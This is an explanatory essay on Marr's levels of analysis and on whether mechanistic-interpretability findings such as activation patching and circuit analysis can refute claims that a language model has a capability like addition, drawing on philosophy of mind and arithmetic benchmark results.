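# Marr's levels of analysis and whether findings about mechanism can refute a claim that an AI system has a capability

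## Marr's three levels and the question they raise about AI capabilities

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways to describe any system that processes information, such as a brain, a cash register or a neural network. The computational level describes which function the system computes and why that function suits the system's task. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to compute it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps or, in a neural network, the weights and units. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the scheme its best-known form in *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982.

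Researchers can now partly work out how an artificial network arrives at its answers, which gives Marr's distinction a new use. Suppose a language model gives correct sums but is found not to carry digits the way children learn to at school. This might mean that the model cannot really add, or only that it adds in an unusual way. The answer depends partly on what "add" means, and therefore on what a function is.

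### One function, two procedures

A function here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever procedure produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) explains that set theory defines a function as a set of argument-value pairs in which no argument has two different values. Two functions are identical if and only if they give the same values for the same arguments.

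The encyclopedia entry gives an example of two procedures that compute the same function. One adds one to a number, and the other adds two and then subtracts one. Given 5, both return 6, but the second reaches 7 first. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which procedure produced them.

In the lambda calculus, a formal notation for defining and applying functions, a function is instead a rule for getting from argument to value. Under that definition, "add one" and "add two, subtract one" may not be the same function. The choice of definition matters because if "function" meant rule, discovering an unexpected rule inside a machine would bear directly on which function it computes. From here on, "function" means the mapping and "algorithm" means the procedure.

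### The cash register

Marr illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of *Vision*. The top level concerns "what the device does and why". The register adds, and Marr describes addition as a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, so the pair (3, 4) maps to 7. Addition has properties that hold however the numbers are written. For example, the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, and adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged.

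The "why" half asks what makes addition, and not multiplication, the right operation for totalling a bill. Marr answers with four rules that shoppers would find obvious:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
3. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
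4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves a total expenditure of zero.

These four conditions don't quite define addition, although Marr says it is a theorem that they do. A register that cubed every price, summed the cubes and took the cube root would also satisfy them, and would charge about $1.26 for two items at a dollar each. Adding a further condition, such as that raising one price by a cent raises the bill by a cent, would rule out every function but addition. The task itself can still dictate the function before anyone has looked inside the machine, as Marr argues, but the example shows how easily a list of reasonable constraints can fit more than one function.

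The second level specifies a representation and an algorithm. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. For example, powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals, and powers of two are obvious in binary. The algorithm depends on the notation. With Arabic numerals, a cash register can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a column exceeds 9, but that procedure doesn't work for Roman numerals. There are usually several possible algorithms even for one notation, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors in their data.

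The third level is the hardware. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same algorithm as the register, even though the register is made of wires and transistors. Marr also gives the example of a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware makes some algorithms more practical than others, and the task limits which algorithms will work, but a wide choice remains at each level. Different algorithms and different hardware can compute the same function, which is called multiple realisation. Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory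 will use a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while an engineer with a laser and photographic plates will perform the same computation with a parallel optical method.

The 1976 version of the scheme had four levels. The working paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) separated the mechanisms an algorithm is committed to, such as adders and memories, from the hardware that realises them, such as transistors and neurons. *Vision* combined the two into one level. Poggio later recalled that he and Marr began with cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the organism, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation as the top level.

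Marr thought the top level was the most important and the most neglected. He compared researchers who look only at neurons to explain perception with someone who hopes to learn how birds fly from their feathers alone, when it takes aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers. In the epilogue of *Vision*, he makes the same point about computers, dismissing the idea of understanding the fast Fourier transform through the transistors of the IBM 370 that runs it. These claims are about explanation, and they alone do not imply that facts about transistors could never show that the machine is computing something other than the Fourier transform.

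### How a transformer produces an answer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or single digits and signs in a small network trained only on sums. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention, which moves information between tokens, ignores their order by itself, so the network also adds a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the token's position (see *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for details). A 1 in the tens place and a 1 in the units place therefore start with different vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads add to every token's vector some information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small feed-forward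 network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) follows these steps in a network that handles strings of digits and plus signs and is small enough to plot. In that network, adding the attention output to a digit's vector moves it into a region where a plus sign is the most likely next token.

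A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, and it produces one output token. To write more, the model appends that token to its input and runs again, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many successive steps the model can carry out in one pass. It can get around this limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, and using it as input before it answers. Developers now train many models to do this. The claim "the model can add" is therefore ambiguous, because a model might get ten-digit sums right when it writes out the carries first but wrong when it has to start its answer immediately.

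### How researchers look inside

Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but they still have to work out what the numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this. It is based on activations, the values that the network's components take while it processes a particular input.

The simplest method is probing. A researcher records activations for many inputs and trains a small separate model to predict some quantity from them, such as whether the units column of a sum produces a carry. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the network does not necessarily use it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) examines this difference with a causal test on arithmetic. Darade and Thorat chose arithmetic because the relations between parts of an input in language and vision are seldom precise enough to define a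 candidate algorithm. Many of the worked cases in this area are sums for the same reason.

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average value, or a value from some other input, and sees how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three forward passes. For addition, the clean run might be on 23 + 45, and the researcher stores all its activations. The corrupt run is then on 23 + 41, where the answer should be 64 instead of 68. The third run repeats the corrupt one with a single component's activation copied over from the clean run. If the answer moves from 64 towards 68, that component carries something that depends on the changed digit and affects the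 sum. This tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher puts a corrupt value into the clean run instead. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calls the method a central experimental tool of the field, and lists locating stored facts and analysing bias among its uses.

Researchers combine many such measurements to find a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. The result can depend on the kind of ablation, and changing the kind can even reverse the ranking of rival discovery methods. For this reason, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, reports several checks instead of a single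 score.

In Marr's terms, a circuit diagram belongs first to the implementation level, where *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places both circuits and activation patching. To infer an algorithm from the diagram, a researcher has to interpret it by stating what each part represents and what the part does with that information. "Finding about mechanism" covers both facts about the parts and conclusions about the algorithm drawn from them.

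### Can a mechanism refute a capability?

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) presents several small transformers that add and subtract with "six nines" accuracy, or roughly one wrong answer in a million. It also describes the further work of establishing that the models are "known-good" as still in progress, which suggests that very high accuracy left some of the researchers' questions unanswered.

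But what could be left to settle? If "can add" names a function, and the network returns the values of that function, then how it gets them looks like a separate matter. The view that no finding about algorithm or implementation can refute a capability claim is the immunity thesis. As an argument it runs:

1. A capability claim states only that a system computes a given function, over a given set of inputs (the domain) and within a given error rate.
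2. Different algorithms, running on different hardware, can compute the same function.
3. A finding about mechanism reveals only which algorithm a system runs, or which parts run it. Such a finding never settles whether the system computes the given function; only its inputs and outputs can settle that.
4. Therefore no finding about mechanism can refute a capability claim.

The argument uses a reduced version of Marr's top level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, equates that level with the system's input–output mapping and goal. This reading is disputed. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators have dropped the "why" from their accounts of this level.

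Marr's own research fits the thesis rather well. He and Poggio proposed two successive algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. They concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain does not use the first, but not that it fails to compute depth from the two images or that they had mistaken the problem. Marr wrote that "the underlying computational theory remained the same in both cases".

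On the same page, though, Marr observes that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Researchers could use these differences to distinguish the two in experiments. Two procedures that give different answers to the same input do not compute the same function over any domain that includes that input.

So premise 3 needs more support than premise 2 can give it. Premise 2 is that many algorithms can compute the same function, but premise 3 starts from an algorithm, and a fully specified deterministic algorithm computes exactly one function. Inputs and outputs may not settle which function a system computes in practice, since nobody can try every sum. Bechtel and Shagrir raise the related question of how anyone works out that a calculator with unfamiliar symbols computes addition and not some other function. Marr's answer was to look for cues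 in the system's environment, but they think he was too optimistic about how often such cues are obvious.

A hypothetical device has returned x + 1 for every input x tried so far, all whole numbers below 1,000. An engineer opens it and finds the rule "add one, unless the number is above 999, in which case return 0". The engineer now knows that the device will return 0 for 1,500, not 1,501, although nobody has tried that input. A defender of the immunity thesis can reply that the device does add one to every number up to 999, and that nobody claimed more.

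## What a capability claim says: function, inputs and permitted error

The engineer and the defender of the immunity thesis agree about everything the x + 1 device does, but disagree about which numbers the claim "this device can add one" was meant to cover. Under Premise 1, a capability claim specifies only a function, a domain and an error rate, so the numbers it covers are assumed to be already settled.

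People who evaluate AI systems often talk this way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as typically a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs or actions. Adding two-digit numbers fits that description well, since there are 8,100 pairs of numbers and each has one right answer. Writing beautiful poetry fits badly. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin) mentions it as an ability that may resist any fixed benchmark. At best, the mapping assigns each request a set of acceptable poems, and readers will disagree about which poems belong in it. Terms such as "search" may name a process rather than a result. Addition is about the easiest case for premise 1, and even there researchers mean different things by "capability".

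### Three conceptions of a capability

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three conceptions of capability. The first is f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, which means that model f has capability g over domain A. Here g is the function the capability term names, such as addition on the real numbers. A is a subset of g's inputs, such as the integers, on which the model reliably matches g. This is premise 1 in symbols, except that the ≈ sign doesn't specify how much error is permitted.

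The second conception identifies a capability with a function that some part of the network computes, for example between two hidden layers. A model can then add if any circuit inside it can add, whether or not that circuit is ever active. This conception is attractive for safety reasons, because a model that never produces a dangerous output today may still contain the machinery for it, and further training could bring that machinery into use. On this conception premise 1 is false. Wrong sums would not refute the claim that a model can add, because the adding circuit might be dormant, but finding that no such circuit exists would. Multiple realisation still applies at the scale of the circuit, which may add by any algorithm.

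The third conception comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Researchers give many questions to many models and look for a few hidden quantities, or latent factors, that account for the pattern of successes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for the probability of a right answer, σ(aθ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a measures how much the question depends on that ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is three units higher succeeds 95% of the time. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different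 questions.

Sums don't fit well on such a scale, because which of two sums is harder may depend on the model. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, which reads numbers in groups of three digits, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. They found no such pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to read digits one at a time. A 31-digit sum may therefore be harder than a 33-digit sum for GPT-5 but easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jo and Wilson object more generally that these theories treat mistakes as random noise, whereas AI systems make systematic mistakes that depend on wording and format.

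A latent-factor claim also offers an explanation of the scores. If an interpretability researcher found that a model answered short sums from a stored table, the scores would stay the same, but it would be harder to attribute them to a general adding ability. So the immunity thesis can be tested fairly only under the first conception, since the other two already treat findings about mechanism as relevant. Anwar and colleagues warn that apparent contradictions will accumulate in the literature if researchers don't state which conception they are using. For example, one team could correctly report an addition circuit in a model that another team has correctly shown to get sums wrong.

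### One set of results, three claims

Under the first conception, a complete claim about addition has the form

Pr<sub>x∼D</sub>[S(x) ≠ g(x)] ≤ ε

For an input x drawn from the domain A according to the distribution D, the chance that system S gives an answer other than g(x) is at most ε.

It is easy to forget to specify how the inputs are distributed. Nine in ten of the whole numbers below 10<sup>100</sup> have exactly 100 digits, so a tester who drew evenly from all of them would almost never try a short sum. Bie and colleagues avoided this by drawing 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Their scoring rule ignored commas and accepted a response if any run of digits in it was right. When the correct sum was 1,234, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passed, while "1 234" failed. They prompted the models to write just the answer. Under these conditions, the accuracy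 of every model without a code tool fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer.

Newer models, with more room to work, do much better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, set 220 problems, 20 at each length: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, and its three mistakes were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. "GPT-6.1 Sol can add" could mean any of these:

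1. It adds two 10-digit numbers with an error rate of at most 15%.
2. It adds two 10-digit numbers with an error rate of at most one in a million.
3. It adds any two numbers of up to 1,000 digits without error.

The results support the first claim. The model got all 20 of the 10-digit sums right, and a system with a 15% error rate would do that only about 4% of the time. The results leave the second claim open, because 20 right answers are almost no evidence that errors are as rare as one in a million. A tester would need about three million sums in a row without a mistake to reach similar confidence. The results refute the third claim, and a single wrong answer would have been enough to do so. A user could not have picked out the wrong answers, because they looked just like the right ones.

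Other thresholds separate the models. On the 40 longest sums, GPT-6.1 Sol made 3 mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5 made 4 and Gemini 4 Argon made 13. If the permitted error rate on such sums is 15%, there is good reason to reject the claim that Gemini has the capability, and no reason yet to reject the same claim about the other two.

A system's error rate at addition depends on which sums it is given, even if it handles every digit equally well. Bie and colleagues propose a simple model based on close carries, the columns that add up to 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying. If a system gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the rest, its probability of correctly adding a sum with n close carries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. About a fifth of columns are close carries. If p is one in a thousand, the system would get 99.6% of 20-digit sums right but only about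 82% of 1,000-digit sums. The model closely fits some of the systems they tested and only roughly fits others.

A capability claim must also specify the system. Mohsenvand's own entry solved all 220 problems with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, plus some extra weights trained for the purpose. The model receives three cells of a worksheet at a time and outputs one step, such as a digit and a carry. An ordinary program writes the step down and moves to the next three cells. There are only 2,446 possible views, 242 of them for addition, and Mohsenvand checked the model on every one. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, shows that a model which is right on every view is right at every length, provided the surrounding program presents only those views and follows a correct procedure. The check and the proof together establish a claim with an infinite domain and no permitted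 error, which no number of test sums could do. The proof depends on the mechanism, because it requires that nothing pass from one step to the next except through the worksheet. The claim is true only of the whole arrangement, since Qwen3.5-0.8B on its own solved at most 23 of the 220 problems.

### Choosing the domain after the answers are in

Anyone who can freely choose the function or the domain can make any capability claim true. Every deterministic system perfectly computes the function that maps each input to whatever the system returns, so computing some function perfectly is no achievement. Choosing the domain freely has the same effect even when the function is fixed. A machine that always prints 57 adds perfectly if the domain contains only pairs of numbers that sum to 57, which make up 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Whenever a tester finds a wrong answer, a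 defender of the claim can drop that input from the domain and still claim perfection. Permitting a high enough error rate would also make the claim true.

Defining the domain as "the inputs this machine gets right" would make a capability claim immune to all evidence, including wrong answers. That doesn't help the immunity thesis, which requires that outputs be able to refute a claim. The obvious remedy is to describe the domain independently of the system's answers, for example as "whole numbers up to 999". A defender of the x + 1 device can therefore restrict the claim to those numbers, but can say that "nobody claimed more" only if the claim included that limit before the engineer opened the device, or if the device's job never involves larger numbers.

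Some would say that the word "add" already fixes the domain. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out that extra digits make the input longer but don't change the rule. In their experiments, models added almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy collapsed at longer ones. A claim restricted to the trained lengths is true of those models, and its domain is legitimate. But the limit comes from how the models were trained, not from addition, so a speaker who just says "it can add" gives listeners no reason to expect one.

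### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin worry that a system can be right by accident, or wrong because it was asked badly. They propose that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant queries whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. A model can therefore have an ability that a bad prompt hides, which is a version of the distinction between competence and performance.

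"Trying" doesn't imply having intentions. An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains it better than aiming at anything else. In Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for this, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The new numbers must change the right answer, so 24 + 33 wouldn't work, because it also equals 57. An output of 57 isn't evidence of addition if the user first told the model to output 57 whatever happens, because replacing 23 with 24 then makes no difference. Nor is it evidence if the user asked for a random number between 50 and 60, because the model is unlikely to produce 57 again when the request is reworded.

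An evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and checks how often the rest succeed. The evaluator fixes the test for attempts in advance, and the test does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so failed attempts stay in the count. These two conditions guard against choosing the domain after seeing the answers. Even so, a model that attempts only three sums out of a thousand and gets all three right would have a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

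Harding and Sharadin's analysis partly supports premise 1. They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised every vase in the test. Kevin lacks the general ability to detect forgeries, but he has the ability in an auction house that only handles those vases. If he instead used a rule of thumb that happened to work for all vases, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. Memorisation matters here only because it would give a wrong answer on some vase in the domain.

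They disagree with premise 1 about what best explains an output. Behaviour alone may not settle this, and they say an investigator may have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. They also allow success itself to depend on internal states, such as whether the model represents a particular property of the input. When mechanism only helps explain an output, a finding about it would usually weaken a capability claim without refuting it. If a researcher showed that a model had recited its correct sums from its training data, those sums would no longer be evidence that it could add, and whether it could would be an open question again. When success is defined partly by internal states, the finding could refute the claim outright, but only because the evaluator had included something about mechanism in the claim.

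### Which function does a language model compute?

A language model uses the same weights to do sums, translate and write poems, so it is not obvious which function belongs at Marr's top level. The function could be predicting the next token, doing what the prompt asks, or doing whichever task the user has in mind.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* starts from the training objective, next-token prediction, because people specified this part of the system. Knowing the objective helps predict mistakes. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Although the objective explains the error, 29 is still the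 right answer under that objective, since an ideal predictor of text in which people count correctly would put 29 after a list of 29 letters.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, agrees that next-token prediction is the computational-level description, but argues that it explains little about the trained system, because many differently organised systems could satisfy the same objective. Kelly compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does. Kelly thinks an account at the algorithmic level is missing. Next-token prediction also isn't the only objective that shapes chat models, since developers usually train them further on people's preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

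Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, instead put particular capabilities at Marr's top level. In their view, researchers learn what a model does, and get some idea of why, by prompting it, while interpretability is strongest at the implementation level. They add that a language model by itself produces only probabilities, not answers, and that researchers need to combine it with a prompt and a decoding method to have a complete system they can evaluate.

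Several descriptions of what a network computes can be true at once, each with its own domain and error rate, which removes much of the conflict between them. Taken literally, the network maps a list of tokens to a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and like every network it computes that function perfectly. With a decoding method and a prompt template such as "What is x + y?", the system maps pairs of numbers to strings of digits, which may or may not match addition. If the decoding method picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same sum can get different answers, and the error rate has to cover that variation. Following the prompt is a broader function, and each task is roughly that function restricted to the prompts that ask for the task.

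Saying that a model only predicts the next token doesn't refute the claim that it can add, because a good enough predictor of correctly worked sums has to produce the right digits. If the model gets sums wrong, a defender can't save the claim by saying that the model's real function is prediction, because the claim was about sums. The training objective still helps explain why the model makes the errors it does. In Marr's cash register example, addition answers both what the device computes and why. A language model may also compute addition, with some rate of error, but the explanation of why it does so goes back to predicting text.

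## What Marr's computational level is taken to mean

Next-token prediction and addition can both look like the top-level description of a language model, partly because Marr never defined the computational level in detail. As Shagrir and Bechtel note in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, he left brief and rather vague remarks about it, along with theories of particular visual tasks, and philosophers have had to work out what he meant. They have proposed at least six interpretations. The claim "this network adds" means something different under each, and a finding about the network's algorithm threatens some versions of the claim more than others.

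| Marr's top level gives | "This network adds" then means | Could a finding about the algorithm count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The phenomenon to be explained | Its giving correct sums is what needs explaining | Not against recorded answers, but against any wider description of them |
| A sketch of a mechanism | It contains an adding mechanism, details to follow | Yes, if the details contradict the sketch |
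| An idealised competence | It would give correct sums if nothing interfered | Yes, if the errors come from its own rules |
| The mathematical function computed | Its outputs are the sums of its inputs | Yes, if the algorithm gives a different value within the domain |
| The optimal solution to a problem | Correct sums are the best answer to its problem | No, unless the claim adds that the network comes close to the optimum |
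| What is computed and why it suits the environment | It computes sums, and sums suit its task | Yes for the function, and sometimes for the fit |

### The phenomenon to be explained

Most interpreters think Marr's computational level just specifies a task, usually as a mapping from the information a system starts with to the information it ends up with. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Shagrir and Bechtel quote, says the task is what needs to be explained and the algorithmic level explains it. Shagrir and Bechtel object that this reading makes the computational level trivial. Neuroscientists knew that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr proposed a computational theory, so they didn't need such a theory to say that the brain turns patterns of light into lines.

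These philosophers use "phenomenon" to mean something regular and repeatable, so a phenomenon goes beyond the data. If a model answered 57 to 23 + 34, its answer is a piece of data, and no finding about the model's internals can change that. The claim that the model adds two-digit numbers describes a phenomenon. This claim also covers sums nobody has tried, and a finding about the algorithm could show that it is wrong about those.

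Research on mechanisms changes how scientists describe phenomena. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of the two pathways that carry visual information from the primary visual cortex. In 1983 researchers linked one pathway to identifying objects and the other to locating them. Later work linked the second to possibilities for action. Nobody had separated these parts of vision before the mechanism was studied, and nobody concluded from the separation that people can't see. Similarly, researchers might find that a model recalls small sums and works out large ones. They would then have two phenomena to explain instead of one, but the model would still add as long as both methods gave correct sums.

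### A sketch of a mechanism

Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that psychologists who break a capacity down into simpler capacities are sketching a mechanism and leaving out some of its structure. Filling in the missing parts turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation. They extend this view to Marr's top two levels, which they say limit the components a mechanism could have and are limited by the components available.

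In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) reconstructs the argument that an account of activities alone is incomplete because every activity involves some object that carries it out. Critics answer that an explanation can be complete for its purpose without mentioning the objects. For example, Saul Sternberg gave people a list of numbers to remember and then asked whether a test number was on it. They took equally long to answer "yes" and "no". Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list before answering, since stopping at a match would have made "yes" answers faster. This explains the response times without mentioning neurons. Rumana thinks the sketch argument holds only for full explanations of individual pieces of behaviour.

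A bigger problem with reading Marr this way, as Shagrir and Bechtel point out, is that a sketch describes the inside of a mechanism, whereas his computational level relates the system to the world outside it.

On this reading, a finding about mechanism could refute a claim because a sketch may leave things out but has to be right about what it includes. For example, finding that a network handles the units and tens columns at once would refute a sketch in which it adds the units first and carries into the tens. A sketch that includes only the claim that the network adds is much harder to contradict, because any adding algorithm, however strange, could supply the missing details.

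### An idealised competence

Marr compared his top level to the linguist Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, and several philosophers have taken the comparison seriously. A theory of competence describes what a system could do without limits on memory, lapses of attention and other interference. Such a theory is attractive because occasional slips don't refute it. Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, imagines a theory of human addition that predicts the answer 93 to "what is 76 + 17?", and a person who says 83. The wrong answer might be evidence against the theory, or it might come from a momentary distraction that the theory was never meant to cover. The theory's mathematics can't determine which explanation is right, because it doesn't specify what the theorist deliberately left out.

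Piccinini, in *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, objects that Marr and Chomsky were describing different things. Chomsky's competence includes a set of rules for producing and recognising sentences, while Marr's computational level gives the mapping from input to output without any rules for carrying it out. This difference matters for the immunity thesis because, if a claim of competence is partly about rules, a finding about the algorithm bears on it directly.

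Even if the claim includes no rules, someone has to decide which errors come from interference. A person who forgot to carry the ten would get 83. If the person's procedure includes carrying and a noise interrupted it, the error doesn't refute the competence claim. If the procedure has no carrying step, there was nothing to interrupt, and 83 is what the procedure gives. This reading therefore comes close to reversing the immunity thesis, because wrong answers that may not refute the claim alone can refute it together with the algorithm.

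### The mathematical function computed

Frances Egan's reading is the closest to premise 1 of the immunity argument. She takes the top level to specify which mathematical function the system computes. In Marr's account, the retina blurs the image and then takes a second derivative of the brightness. That operation is the same whether the numbers stand for brightness or for something else. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) accepts that explaining sight also requires facts about the environment, but thinks the function explains something by itself. Mathematicians already understand addition and integration, so someone who recognises a device as an adder can make sense of what might otherwise look like a jumble of inputs and outputs, and predict what the device will do with new inputs. The function also makes it possible to call an output a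 mistake. If a hand overshoots a cup, the cause may be that the motor system miscalculated the distance, but a purely physical description of the neurons would not identify this as a miscalculation.

This puts Egan at odds with philosophers such as David Kaplan, who hold that a model explains a capacity only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism. But Egan claims that a function can explain without an account of the mechanism, not that no finding about the mechanism could show the function to be the wrong one. Egan's definition of an adder allows for such a finding. A physical system adds if some mapping from its states to numbers turns its causal transitions into sums, so that entering the state for n and then the state for m always causes it to enter the state for n + m. If an engineer found that the states for 7 and 5 lead to the state for 13 in normal working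 conditions, that would refute the claim that the system adds under that mapping. Egan also says that knowing the neural architecture would make a proposed function more probable, so presumably the wrong architecture would make it less probable.

Philosophers disagree about how literally to take claims that a physical system computes a function. A pocket calculator, for example, has a finite display, while addition covers infinitely many numbers. Kirchhoff, in *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*, accuses Egan of confusing the model with the system it models. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan grants that the description is idealised but resists the conclusion that it isn't literally true. If Kirchhoff is right, such descriptions are hard to refute simply because nobody means them literally.

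The mapping from states to numbers raises a more serious difficulty. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes an electronic gate that gives a high output if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high means "true", the gate computes OR. If low means "true", it computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir imagines connecting the same gate to pressure sensors and an arm in two different ways, so that OR explains the arm's movement in one set-up and AND explains it in the other. He concludes that something outside the gate, most likely what the voltages represent, helps determine which function it computes.

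This is mainly a problem for claims about a circuit inside a language model, because there is no agreed interpretation of the activations. It matters little for the model's written sums, since everyone already agrees what the digits in "57" stand for.

### The optimal solution to a problem

In rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson developed, a researcher describes the task a mind faces, works out the best possible solution, and compares it with what people do. Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* explains how this method became central to the Bayesian approach, which treats many tasks as drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence and uses probability theory to find the best answer. Many kinds of behaviour come surprisingly close to that answer. When they do, a single formula describes what the system does and suggests that it does this because it is optimal.

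Critics object that when a system's behaviour differs from the optimum, researchers often adjust their description of the task until the optimum fits the data. This looks a lot like choosing a capability's domain after seeing the answers. Zednik reports that defenders consider such adjustment an efficient way to find a good description. They may be right, but a fit reached this way needs testing on new data. Danks adds that optimality explains why a system behaves as it does only if some pressure pushed it towards the optimum, and that researchers frequently don't show that there was such pressure.

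Taken strictly, a claim about the optimum describes the problem, not the system. The best answer to 76 + 17 is 93, whatever algorithm someone uses and whatever answer they give. The immunity thesis therefore holds on this reading, but its defenders shouldn't welcome that, because wrong answers couldn't refute the claim either. Bechtel and Shagrir similarly distinguish Marr from the Bayesians. Marr wanted to describe the function a system actually computes, though in idealised form, while Bayesian models describe the function it should compute and assume that it comes close to doing so. Once that assumption is part of the claim, an algorithm that departs far from the optimum counts against it.

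Danks also describes a kind of model that doesn't fit anywhere in Marr's scheme. It specifies which outputs people produce, but not whether they should produce them or how they do it. It therefore lacks both the "why" of a computational-level model and the steps of an algorithmic one. "This network can add", in the sense of premise 1, is this kind of claim. If Danks is right, the claim doesn't belong to Marr's top level, so appealing to that level's independence doesn't defend it.

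### The neural integrator

Shagrir and Bechtel restore the question of why a system computes what it does. On their reading, the computational level specifies a mathematical function and shows how that function matches a relation in the world. Their main example from vision is matching points in the left eye's image to the corresponding points in the right eye's. Marr and Poggio proposed that the brain matches each point at most once and prefers matches that make depth vary smoothly. This works because real surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the brain could compute the same function and get the matches wrong.

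Their neural integrator shows the idea more fully. It is a network in the brainstem that helps control where the eyes point. It receives signals for the velocity of the eyes and produces signals for their position. In the world, these quantities are related by integration:

x(t) = x(0) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> v(s) ds

Here x is the position of the eyes and v is their velocity. Eyes that turn right at 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second end up 10 degrees further right. If they then turn left by 4 degrees, they are 6 degrees right of where they started. The network has to reach the same result from its own signals, and it does so by keeping a running total, adding for movement in one direction and subtracting for the other.

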